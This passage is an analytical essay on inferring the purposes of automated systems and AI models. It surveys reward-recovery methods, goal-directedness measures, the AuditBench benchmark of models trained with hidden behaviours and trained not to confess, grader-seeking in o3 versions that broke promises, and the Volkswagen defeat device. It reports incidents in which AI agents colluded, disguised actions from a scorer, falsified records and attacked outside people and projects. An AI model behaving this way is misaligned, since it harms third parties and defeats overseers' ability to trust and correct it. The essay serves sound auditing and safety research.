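Sometimes the auditor starts with a list of permitted purposes, as is common with privacy rules. American hospitals, for example, may use a patient's record for treatment and certain other listed purposes. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defined when an action is "for" a purpose so that an auditor could check a log against such rules.

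On their account, an action is for a purpose if someone chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The action doesn't have to succeed, since a medical test can be for diagnosis and still find nothing. It also doesn't have to be necessary. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, sending the record to one of them is still for diagnosis. But an action is redundant, and so not for the purpose, if the plan would have worked just as well without it.

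Their main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He sends a patient's X-ray to his own practice and says that it was for treatment. The auditor suspects that it was for profit and builds a model of the doctor's choices:

1. The doctor takes an X-ray. There is a 90 per cent chance that he can make a diagnosis from it straight away.
2. Otherwise he has to send it to the practice, where the analysis leads to a diagnosis 80 per cent of the time.
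3. A diagnosis earns 12 points for the purpose of treatment, and nothing else earns any.

The auditor then works out the best plans for the treatment objective and checks whether the log fits one. Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the doctor made the referral anyway before making the diagnosis. With a discount factor of 0.9, an immediate diagnosis is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points, and a delayed one is worth 0.9² × 12 = 9.72. No optimal plan for treatment includes the referral, so the auditor can rule out treatment as the objective.

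Suppose instead that the X-ray was unclear. Sending it is now part of the best plan for treatment, but a doctor who earned money from each referral would also send it, so the log fits both purposes. To prove that the referral was for treatment, the auditor would have to rule out every other purpose that could have led to it, which Tschantz and colleagues consider "practically impossible".

Ruling out a purpose is easier than confirming one, because a single action that no good plan for that purpose would contain is enough to refute it. For example, one misplaced flight refutes a site's claim to sort by price. An action that fits the plan is weaker evidence, since plans for other purposes may contain it too. The same logic can clear someone of suspicion. If a rule forbids doctors from making referrals for profit, and a doctor's logged actions do not fit any good plan for making a profit, the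 doctor has complied.

More records would only partly help the auditor judge why the doctor sent the unclear X-ray. On the numbers Tschantz and colleagues give, a doctor who cared only about profit would send the clear X-rays too, so they seem mistaken to say that his whole strategy, including diagnosing at once from a clear X-ray, could serve profit equally well. A long record of clear X-rays that he did not send would count against pure profit, but it would not exclude a doctor who wants to treat patients well and also chooses his own practice over an equally good rival. They admit that mixed purposes are hard to handle, partly because nobody understands human planning well enough.

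When the benefits office stops a payment before an investigator has looked at it, the action fits both a plan to find overpayments and a plan to save money. Keeping the payment stopped for weeks after the investigator has confirmed that it was correct does nothing to find overpayments, so the auditor can rule out that purpose for the delay if the office plans competently. But a paperwork backlog, or a legal check missing from the auditor's model, could produce the same record. Tschantz and colleagues assume a rational planner, which makes ruling out a purpose look more certain than it usually is in an office.

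### A distribution over rewards

Researchers have begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They usually test a method by training a model on a known reward, then checking how much of that reward the method recovers without access to it. This test doesn't show whether the model has a goal of its own, since a reward can summarise a model's behaviour without existing inside the model.

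Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so reporting only one can give a false impression of certainty. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed giving each candidate reward a probability and updating it as evidence comes in. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea to language models.

They took models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters and trained a copy of each to write less offensive text, using the score of a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave both versions the same prompts and collected the replies in pairs. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, and that

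P(trained model's reply is preferred) = σ(α × difference in reward)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and α is a fixed scale. The method starts by treating all the features alike and shifts its probabilities towards weights that would explain why training favoured one reply over the other. It does this in five rounds, and each round starts from the previous round's conclusions.

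For a model with about a billion parameters, the reward recovered over five rounds identified the trained model's reply in about 75 per cent of pairs. A single-round version did equally well, at 76 per cent, but left a much wider range of possible weights. On a logarithmic measure of that range, the single round scored −196 and the five rounds −897. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that working in rounds removes much of the ambiguity.

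That is probably too generous, because a narrower range shows only that the method's estimate has become less uncertain, which is useful only if the estimate is also accurate. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether evidence arrives all at once or in batches, so if both versions used the same pairs, some of the narrowing must come from the method's approximations. The extra rounds did bring some improvement, since the five-round version was somewhat better at classifying individual texts as offensive or inoffensive.

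A more convincing test was to train the original model again on the recovered reward. The reward recovered after one round of evidence led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The model avoided offensive words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". When trained on the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent, relevant text, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the original classifier. An auditor may therefore recover a reward that fits past behaviour reasonably well but badly mispredicts what would happen if a system pursued it harder.

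The method can also show when its own answer is unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested which of several measures could identify the resulting replies. When they compared an affected reply with a normal one, the spread of the candidate rewards was wider for the affected reply about 87 per cent of the time. The toxicity classifier's score distinguished the two correctly about 57 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

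The conditions in these experiments were favourable because the researchers knew the true objective, which came from a single classifier, and the models were far smaller than those companies now deploy. When they tried a reward for helpfulness, using a model eight times larger raised accuracy only from 72.5 to 72.9 per cent. A simple weighted sum may also be too crude for an objective with many interacting parts.

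### Looking for reward hacking

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a more flexible model of the reward and then looked inside it. They too compare a model before and after training. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the original, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. If the trained model follows the usual formula for this kind of training, the network's score for a response approaches

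log (probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for that prompt

Suppose training made a model eight times as likely to refuse a certain request and half as likely to answer it in full. The refusal's score is log 8 ≈ 2.1 and the full answer's is log 0.5 ≈ −0.7, so the reward is about 2.8 higher for refusing. The unknown constant cancels when the auditor compares two responses to the same prompt, but not when the prompts differ, so the method cannot show that the model received more reward for discussing one subject than another.

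Beigi and colleagues tested the method on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. They also trained a new model on each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the model under study 46 to 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. A standard training method that recovers no separate reward came slightly closer to 50 per cent, so matching the behaviour does not prove that the recovered reward is the right explanation for it.

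Beigi and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature adds to the reward or subtracts from it, so an auditor can see how much each one contributes. To find suspicious features, they collected responses known to exploit the reward and flagged any feature whose contribution on those responses was at least two standard deviations above its usual level.

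The method flagged 22 features in a model that had learned to write too much, and these fell into four groups: long elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. It flagged 19 in an overcautious model, including stock refusals and hedging. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the features influenced the behaviour.

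An auditor needs both versions of the model and about 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking to use the method, so it works best for problems that somebody has already noticed. Labelling the examples also requires a judgment about the model's purpose that cannot be drawn from its behaviour. Beigi and colleagues could call the extra refusals hacking because they had decided that the model should answer harmless requests. A company that wanted above all to avoid complaints might look at the same 19 features and conclude that training had worked.

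## Whether a trained model has a goal of its own

In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. While the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, nobody could have told which of the two it had learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a model that produces the right output for the wrong reason.

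Nobody wanted the program to run to the right, and doing so serves nobody once the coin is somewhere else. So if the program has a goal at all, the goal is its own, which would contradict Popa's view that any goals a machine sets for itself serve people's goals.

A trained model may not have a goal of its own. Inverse reinforcement learning could recover "move right" as a reward that fits the model's behaviour, but other rewards would fit too, and all of them might only summarise a habit. Whether the model has a goal or only a habit matters to an auditor because a system pursuing a goal will look for another way to reach it when circumstances change, while a habit will continue unchanged.

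### Treating a system as if it wanted something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do: from its physics, from its design, or from what it would sensibly do if it had certain desires and beliefs. He called the last the intentional stance. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that people turn to it when a system is too complex for the other two.

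An engineer can calculate a claim's score from the benefits program's model and gains nothing by assuming that the program wants to stop the payment. Assuming a goal may be more useful with an AI agent, a language model that works through a long task in many steps. Nobody could predict the agent's next hour of work from its weights, but someone who assumes it is trying to make the tests pass might predict a good deal of it.

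On Dennett's view, successful prediction is all that justifies talk of goals, and two observers can credit one system with different goals and both be right. A rival tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, treats a reason as something inside the agent that causes the action. An auditor who sides with Dennett will study behaviour, and one who sides with Davidson will also want to look inside. (When researchers say that a model "believes" or "wants" something, they usually mean it in Dennett's sense, which implies nothing about consciousness.)

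Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure in 2024. As Rajcic and Søgaard report it, a decision is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it serves that goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze passes ten junctions with two exits each and takes the exit towards some cheese nine times. If the mouse chooses at random, that exact sequence of choices has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If it wants the cheese and errs one time in ten, the probability is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, which is about 40 times as high.

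Tom Everitt and colleagues first test what a system can do, then measure how much of that ability it uses on the task. They do this because a low score on the task alone could reflect weak ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell, for example, would do badly at finding cheese however much it wanted it.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a broader score for regulators. Evaluators would give a system 0 to 4 points each for purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, and average them. The average measures how much a system behaves like something with goals, but doesn't identify those goals. It can also hide a very low score on one criterion. A system with no foresight and full marks for everything else would average 3.2, which falls in the second-highest of five levels. Nobody has validated the score yet, and Chiappetta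 and Mahari warn that systems could game it.

### The argument that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their technical objections is that if a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. Another is that a stone also counts as optimal at seeking cheese, because it can't do anything else. MacDermott's measure should rule out both cases, since it gives a score of zero when a system cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether a system can affect the outcome depends on how the observer models the situation.

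Their better objection is that a goal can be described in more or less detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want cheese only if it can eat it now. Each added condition produces another goal that fits the same runs through the maze.

Inferring an agent's goal is even harder when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer then has to model each mouse's view of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

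Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not remove the difficulty of identifying its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal workings. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that responds only to yellow things can reliably find cheese without any internal representation of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but the classifier did no better than chance.

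That experiment only weakly supports such a general conclusion. Many arrangements of weights can produce the same behaviour, so raw weights are a poor source of evidence, and most researchers instead study a network's activity while it runs. The argument about description is much stronger. It shows that a goal has no single correct description, but an auditor can still rule out some descriptions. The auditor can swap the cheese to test whether the mouse is seeking that particular cheese or any cheese, and can run a similar test in the coin game by moving the coin.

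Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful, as long as people take them to show how well a description fits. They prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations, though observers would still have to decide what to watch for.

Courts attribute intent to people without any such measure. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended, and had to judge from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. As Ashton points out, an algorithm can be inspected. But some learning systems never predict the results of their actions, so there may be no forecast inside.

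### A model that acts on a wrong map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave the model a text map of a small maze, asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time, and compared each move with the shortest route.

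The model's moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. On these results, the model seems to be trying to reach the goal but performs worse in larger mazes.

Then the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, the model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its moves alone do not show whether it had a weak preference for keys or was pursuing only the goal and misjudged what would help.

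To see what information the model was using, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true positions, but was less precise about walls. They then worked out the best moves on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. Many of the mistakes therefore look like sensible moves by a system with bad information.

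This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because evidence about what a system has registered helps to distinguish a strange aim from a poor attempt at an ordinary one. But 58 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has only four possible moves and more than one is often optimal, so some wrong moves would match a blurred map by luck. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did.

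It is also unclear whether the model uses the decoded map, which could be a by-product of whatever guides its choices. Those choices did not change when the researchers altered activity in a single layer at the points where the probe had read it. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the tokens (pieces of text) that described the maze or at the token just before the move.

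### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

Nobody can check whether the researchers correctly explained GPT-OSS-20B's purpose with the key, because nobody knows that purpose for certain. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the behaviours themselves. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to show one of 14 behaviours each. These included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and steering users towards emotional attachment.

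Researchers trained each behaviour into copies of a model in two ways. One set of copies learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other set learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model of the same name had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated questioner extracted confessions, a language model rewrote the answers to remove the admission, and the researchers trained the models on the rewritten answers. Half of the models were also trained on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made them less likely to confess. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession produced 56 models.

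The auditor was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
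| A helper model sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

This result allowed ten guesses, so an auditor who had to give a regulator one answer would do worse. Without the helper model, the first three techniques were no better than chat. In two-thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never used it.

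### Why looking inside helped less

Five tools that read or altered the models' internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The same tools lowered the rate by nearly four points on models with the stronger training against confession.

Some of the tools misled the agent. When it adjusted a model's activity towards honesty, the model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. In other runs, the evidence was good but the agent failed to interpret it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Beigi and colleagues used to study rewards, showed activity connected with the format of programming contests, but the agent then asked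 only general questions about puzzles and code.

The same tool, an autoencoder, worked well on another model, one of the easiest, which was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, because the tool pointed it towards AI policy. With plain-text continuation, it found the behaviour in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator by late-2026 standards. Their results are therefore better evidence of how hard internal readings are to use than of how much information those readings contain.

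### From planted behaviours to natural ones

The planting method made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest models and 22.2 per cent of audits of the hardest. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

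Plain-text continuation worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with success rates above 80 per cent. This makes sense, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may reproduce one when it continues a text. Similarly, a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic when it wrote the user's side of a chat, and the agent followed up on that clue. In cases like these, the auditor is partly recovering training documents, which don't exist for a behaviour that arises by accident.

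Planted behaviours may also be easier to find because narrow extra training tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while a behaviour that developed over the whole of training could be spread more widely. Llama also had quirks that had not been planted, so an agent could report one correctly and still fail the test.

AuditBench therefore gives an auditor a reason to distrust a clean result. If an investigation misses most of the behaviours planted in the hardest models, its failure to find a natural one is weak evidence that none exists. The benchmark provides less evidence about whether models have goals. A model that grows more peppy as a conversation goes on has a habit rather than a goal, and the same is probably true of one that always flatters. The model that steers conversations towards attachment is closer to having a goal, but the agent only had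 to describe the model's behaviour, not show that the model would find another way to the same end if the first were blocked.

### Graders, users and versions of o3

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a goal that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. A model trained on an automated grader's scores could learn to do what its developers want or what it predicts the grader will reward. These goals lead to different behavior only when they conflict.

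The obvious test is to tell a model that the grader and the user want different things and see which it sides with, but this can fail because a capable model may not believe the claim or may recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its choice was not evidence that it was loyal to them.

The researchers therefore trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers style A and the users prefer style B, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them. If each copy then uses the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the model is sensitive to what it thinks graders reward.

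The documents had to describe both parties. In early trials they described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that reads only about graders could likewise infer that users agree with them.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the method could tell them apart. It mostly could, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training had only partly reversed this.

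They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They began with trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, where a model has no other reason to prefer either side. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. When the documents set any two of those three against each other, the results changed much less from version to version. On some sets of tasks the trend was weak or uncertain.

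The most striking result concerned honesty. A supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a certain editing tool, and the model then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
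| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues generally compare odds because percentages have little room to change near 0 or 100. For the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87/0.13 ≈ 6.7 in one case and 0.09/0.91 ≈ 0.1 in the other, a ratio of about 68. For the early version, the ratio was about 2. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

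The late version broke the promise about as often before it had read any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, which it had probably already assumed. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, and it then kept its promises even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

This is good evidence of an aim that OpenAI did not intend. That aim explains the model's choices better than the users' or the developer's wishes do, and it predicted what the model would do when the grader's preference changed. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and OpenAI did not release these versions. Training on the documents may also have changed the model in ways that nobody measured.

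Højmark and colleagues do not say whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because both would produce the same results while a grader is present. They also treat reward-seeking as a tendency on certain kinds of task, so a model might seek the grader's approval when it writes code but not in conversation.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Someone investigating an incident afterwards usually has to start from records of what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were meant to work separately on security exercises, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

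The natural guess is that they wanted to steal the answers. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, for these reasons:

- Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, and were already confident of this. Somebody else's solution would not have helped them.
- They already had an illegitimate way to produce the string that counted as the right answer.
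- They believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. What they lacked was a way to satisfy that check.

OpenAI had not set up such a check. The attack was pointless under the real scorer and makes sense only given what the agents believed. An investigator who inferred the motive from the true situation would have got it wrong, as would someone who judged the maze-running model only against the real maze.

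Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own exercises. This is weak evidence that they cared about more than their own scores, because the volunteers seem to have had little to lose. The agents who recruited them looked for those with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had nothing to lose because the scorer would reject it anyway. METR also reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and one researcher said that their training had sometimes involved working together.

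METR had about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. No person could read them all in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an action was malicious. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the records, though the cases METR found were small tests.

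The investigators could say which motive best fitted the records, but without access to the main model they could not change what an agent believed and see whether it still attacked.

### Testing a motive by replaying an incident

Agents also attacked outsiders during tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In late July 2026, the institute had AI agents attempt security challenges 122 times. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that in ten of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents that tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute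 knew of no resulting harm, according to *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

A charitable explanation is that the model thought none of the people involved were real, which is quite plausible for a security test. Anthropic reports four other incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

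An investigator with access to the model could test this explanation by replaying the scenario and changing one fact at a time. One set of runs would use the original instructions, and another would add that the maintainer is a real person with no connection to the test. If attacks were much rarer with the added information, the model's mistake about who was real would explain a good deal of its behaviour. If the attack rate stayed the same, that mistake would probably not be the main cause.

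Even then, the model might take the added sentence as part of the test. For much the same reason, Højmark and colleagues gave the model its false beliefs through training. A drop in attacks would also be ambiguous, because it could come from the model's concern for a real person or from its suspicion that it was being watched.

### A model's own account of its aims

According to METR, agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and did it anyway. A model that calls an attack harmful therefore shows that it can recognise harm, but not that avoiding harm guides its actions. People also fail to live up to what they say, but a model's words and conduct can also differ because its developer can train its answers about itself separately from its conduct.

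AuditBench shows how easily training can make a model's self-reports unreliable. Models trained not to confess their planted behaviours still showed them but admitted them far less often. A denial is therefore almost worthless as evidence unless the auditor knows how the developer trained the model to answer questions about its own behaviour.

Admissions are more useful, but they need checking too. Sheshadri and colleagues take the early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviours. Models that had learned from documents may have been repeating what the documents said. Those that had learned only from conversations had read no such description, so their confessions are better evidence of some self-knowledge. Both kinds of confession are more credible than the admissions produced by adjusting a model towards honesty, many of which were false. Similarly, a chatbot that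 says its purpose is to help people may be repeating its developer's stated purpose, so an auditor should not count its statement as a second source.

What a model writes while it works, which for many models includes their reasoning before they act, is usually better evidence than what it says in an interview. In one record, the late version of o3 noted that its plan was "explicit deception" and then carried it out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took great care to disguise their actions from the scorer but discussed the disguise openly in their reasoning. METR thinks this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so training gives them little reason to hide it. A developer who rewarded innocent-looking reasoning could lose this source of evidence.

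Even a model's honest reasoning leaves things out. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their records but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. When a model writes down a reason, its final action often does not follow from it.

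An auditor can learn the most from a model's account of its own behavior by testing it as a prediction. If the account is that the model broke a promise because the grader rewards finished work, the auditor can change what the model believes about the grader and see whether it keeps its next promise.

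## Telling a disguised purpose from a mistake

Companies and public bodies also say what their systems are for. An auditor can change a model's beliefs and rerun it, but can't do this with an organization, so when a system keeps doing something its stated purpose doesn't explain, the auditor has to work from records of what people knew and wanted.

A pretext is a stated purpose that somebody gives in order to hide a different one. It takes more than a false description. Suppose the benefits office says that its program finds overpayments, while most of the payments it stops are correct. This could happen in at least four ways:

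- The managers tested the program properly and believe the manual, but the test files were unlike today's claims. This is an error.
- They believe the manual but never counted the correct payments that the program stopped, although counting them would have been easy. This is negligence.
- They know about the wrongful stops, say so in public, and think that catching overpayments justifies them. Campaigners think it doesn't. This is an honest disagreement about aims.
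- They want the money that the stops save, and talk about overpayments because the public would not accept the real reason. Only this is a pretext.

A program can produce the same outputs whether its purpose is disguised or it contains a mistake. A mistake can also become a disguise without any change to the program. If managers discover an error, decide they like the savings, and keep quoting the manual, the manual's stated purpose becomes a pretext, even though it wasn't one before.

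### How American courts infer a motive

Courts have long had to infer officials' motives when the officials would not state them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977) set out the kinds of evidence courts can use. A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 low- and moderate-income homes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The village board voted 6 to 1 to keep the site zoned for single-family houses, and the developer sued, alleging racial discrimination.

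The Court held that a decision's unequal effect does not prove a discriminatory purpose, except in rare cases where the pattern is too stark to explain in any other way. Otherwise, plaintiffs need other evidence too, and the Court listed some without claiming the list was complete. They must show that race was "a motivating factor", but not that it was the only or main one, because officials seldom act for a single reason. Even then, the officials can win by showing they would have made the same decision if race had played no part.

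This rule covers racial discrimination by governments, and fraud and competition law have their own tests. As a checklist, though, it transfers well to software:

| Factor | In Arlington Heights | In software records |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the homes | Output logs, broken down by who is affected |
| Background | The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959 | Earlier versions, old complaints, past disputes over the same rule |
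| Sequence of events | The zoning did not suddenly change when the developer appeared | Dates of code and configuration changes, set beside budgets, complaints and inspections |
| Departures from procedure | Nobody asked the village planner for an opinion | Changes released without the usual review or test |
| Departures from the usual criteria | The village had refused other requests under the same policy | A release that fails a standard applied to other releases |
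| Statements made at the time | The minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning | Tickets, chats, meeting notes, the comments engineers attach to each change |

The developer lost. The Court found the village planner's silence "curious", but the plaintiffs had not shown what part the planner normally played in such decisions. Auditors can easily make the same mistake, for example by treating an unreviewed change to the benefits program's threshold as suspicious when half of all changes go in without review.

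Software records are better than zoning records on timing, since engineers' tools log who made each change and when. If managers lowered the threshold the day after a warning about the budget, the timing suggests a motive. To answer the "same decision" question, the auditor can check whether they also lowered it in years when the budget was healthy, perhaps because investigators had spare time each winter. If they did, the warning probably made no difference.

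### Volkswagen's acoustic function

Volkswagen's diesel software was an ordinary program that had learned nothing from data. It makes an unusually clear case because outsiders have read the code and the company has admitted why it was there. American regulators certify a new car by running it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, studied the software in the unit that controls the engine, using copies from Volkswagen's repair portal and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. They found a block of logic that its documentation calls the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. In the later versions it worked roughly like this:

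1. When the engine starts, the software assumes that a test may be under way, as long as a few temperatures and the air pressure are within very wide limits.
2. It records how far the car has travelled and how long it has been moving.
3. It compares these figures with seven pairs of curves. Each pair gives the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by each moment if it were following a particular schedule.
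4. Once the car has strayed outside every pair, the software concludes that nobody is testing it and changes the settings for fuel injection and other emission controls.

Several of the pairs of curves closely fit official test schedules. If a schedule takes a car about 6 kilometres in its first ten minutes, a car that has gone 9 kilometres by then is not following it. Versions from 2005 had no such curves, but there were five pairs by May 2007 and seven by early 2009. The name may have been accurate at first, since the condition originally altered fuel injection, which affects how noisy a diesel is, but names in code are weak evidence anyway.

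The code shows what the software did but not who wanted it to do so. Volkswagen provided that information in a 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. According to the facts the company accepted, supervisors had realised that they could not build a diesel that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that the acoustic function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it existed to cheat the test schedule, and could "absolutely not be used" in that form for the American cars. Other engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

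A later episode in the agreement is even more revealing, because it began with a real fault. In 2012 hardware was failing in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could withstand for long. If they were right, the cars were polluting less than Volkswagen had planned. The engineers treated this clean running on the road as the malfunction, and made the cars start in road mode and switch to the cleaner mode only when they detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers.

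Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the resulting update was meant to improve the cars. This was partly true, because the update reduced stress on the emission controls, but it was still a pretext. When a university study found cars emitting up to about 40 times the permitted amount on the road, staff gave California's regulator false explanations, including driving patterns. Some employees later destroyed documents because they expected an order to preserve them.

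Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. Its admission establishes what the software was for, but not how much the management board knew, because Volkswagen negotiated the wording, which attributes the scheme to supervisors below the board.

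### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Even without the emails, the curves would have been strong evidence that the behavior was deliberate. A bug appears wherever the conditions that trigger it occur, and there is no reason for those conditions to match a regulator's test schedule. The distance a car has covered since it set off is of little use for working out what the engine needs, but very useful for detecting a laboratory test. The default setting is also evidence of intent. The software assumed a test until it could rule one out, so its mistakes would tend to make the car run too cleanly, which would not get Volkswagen caught.

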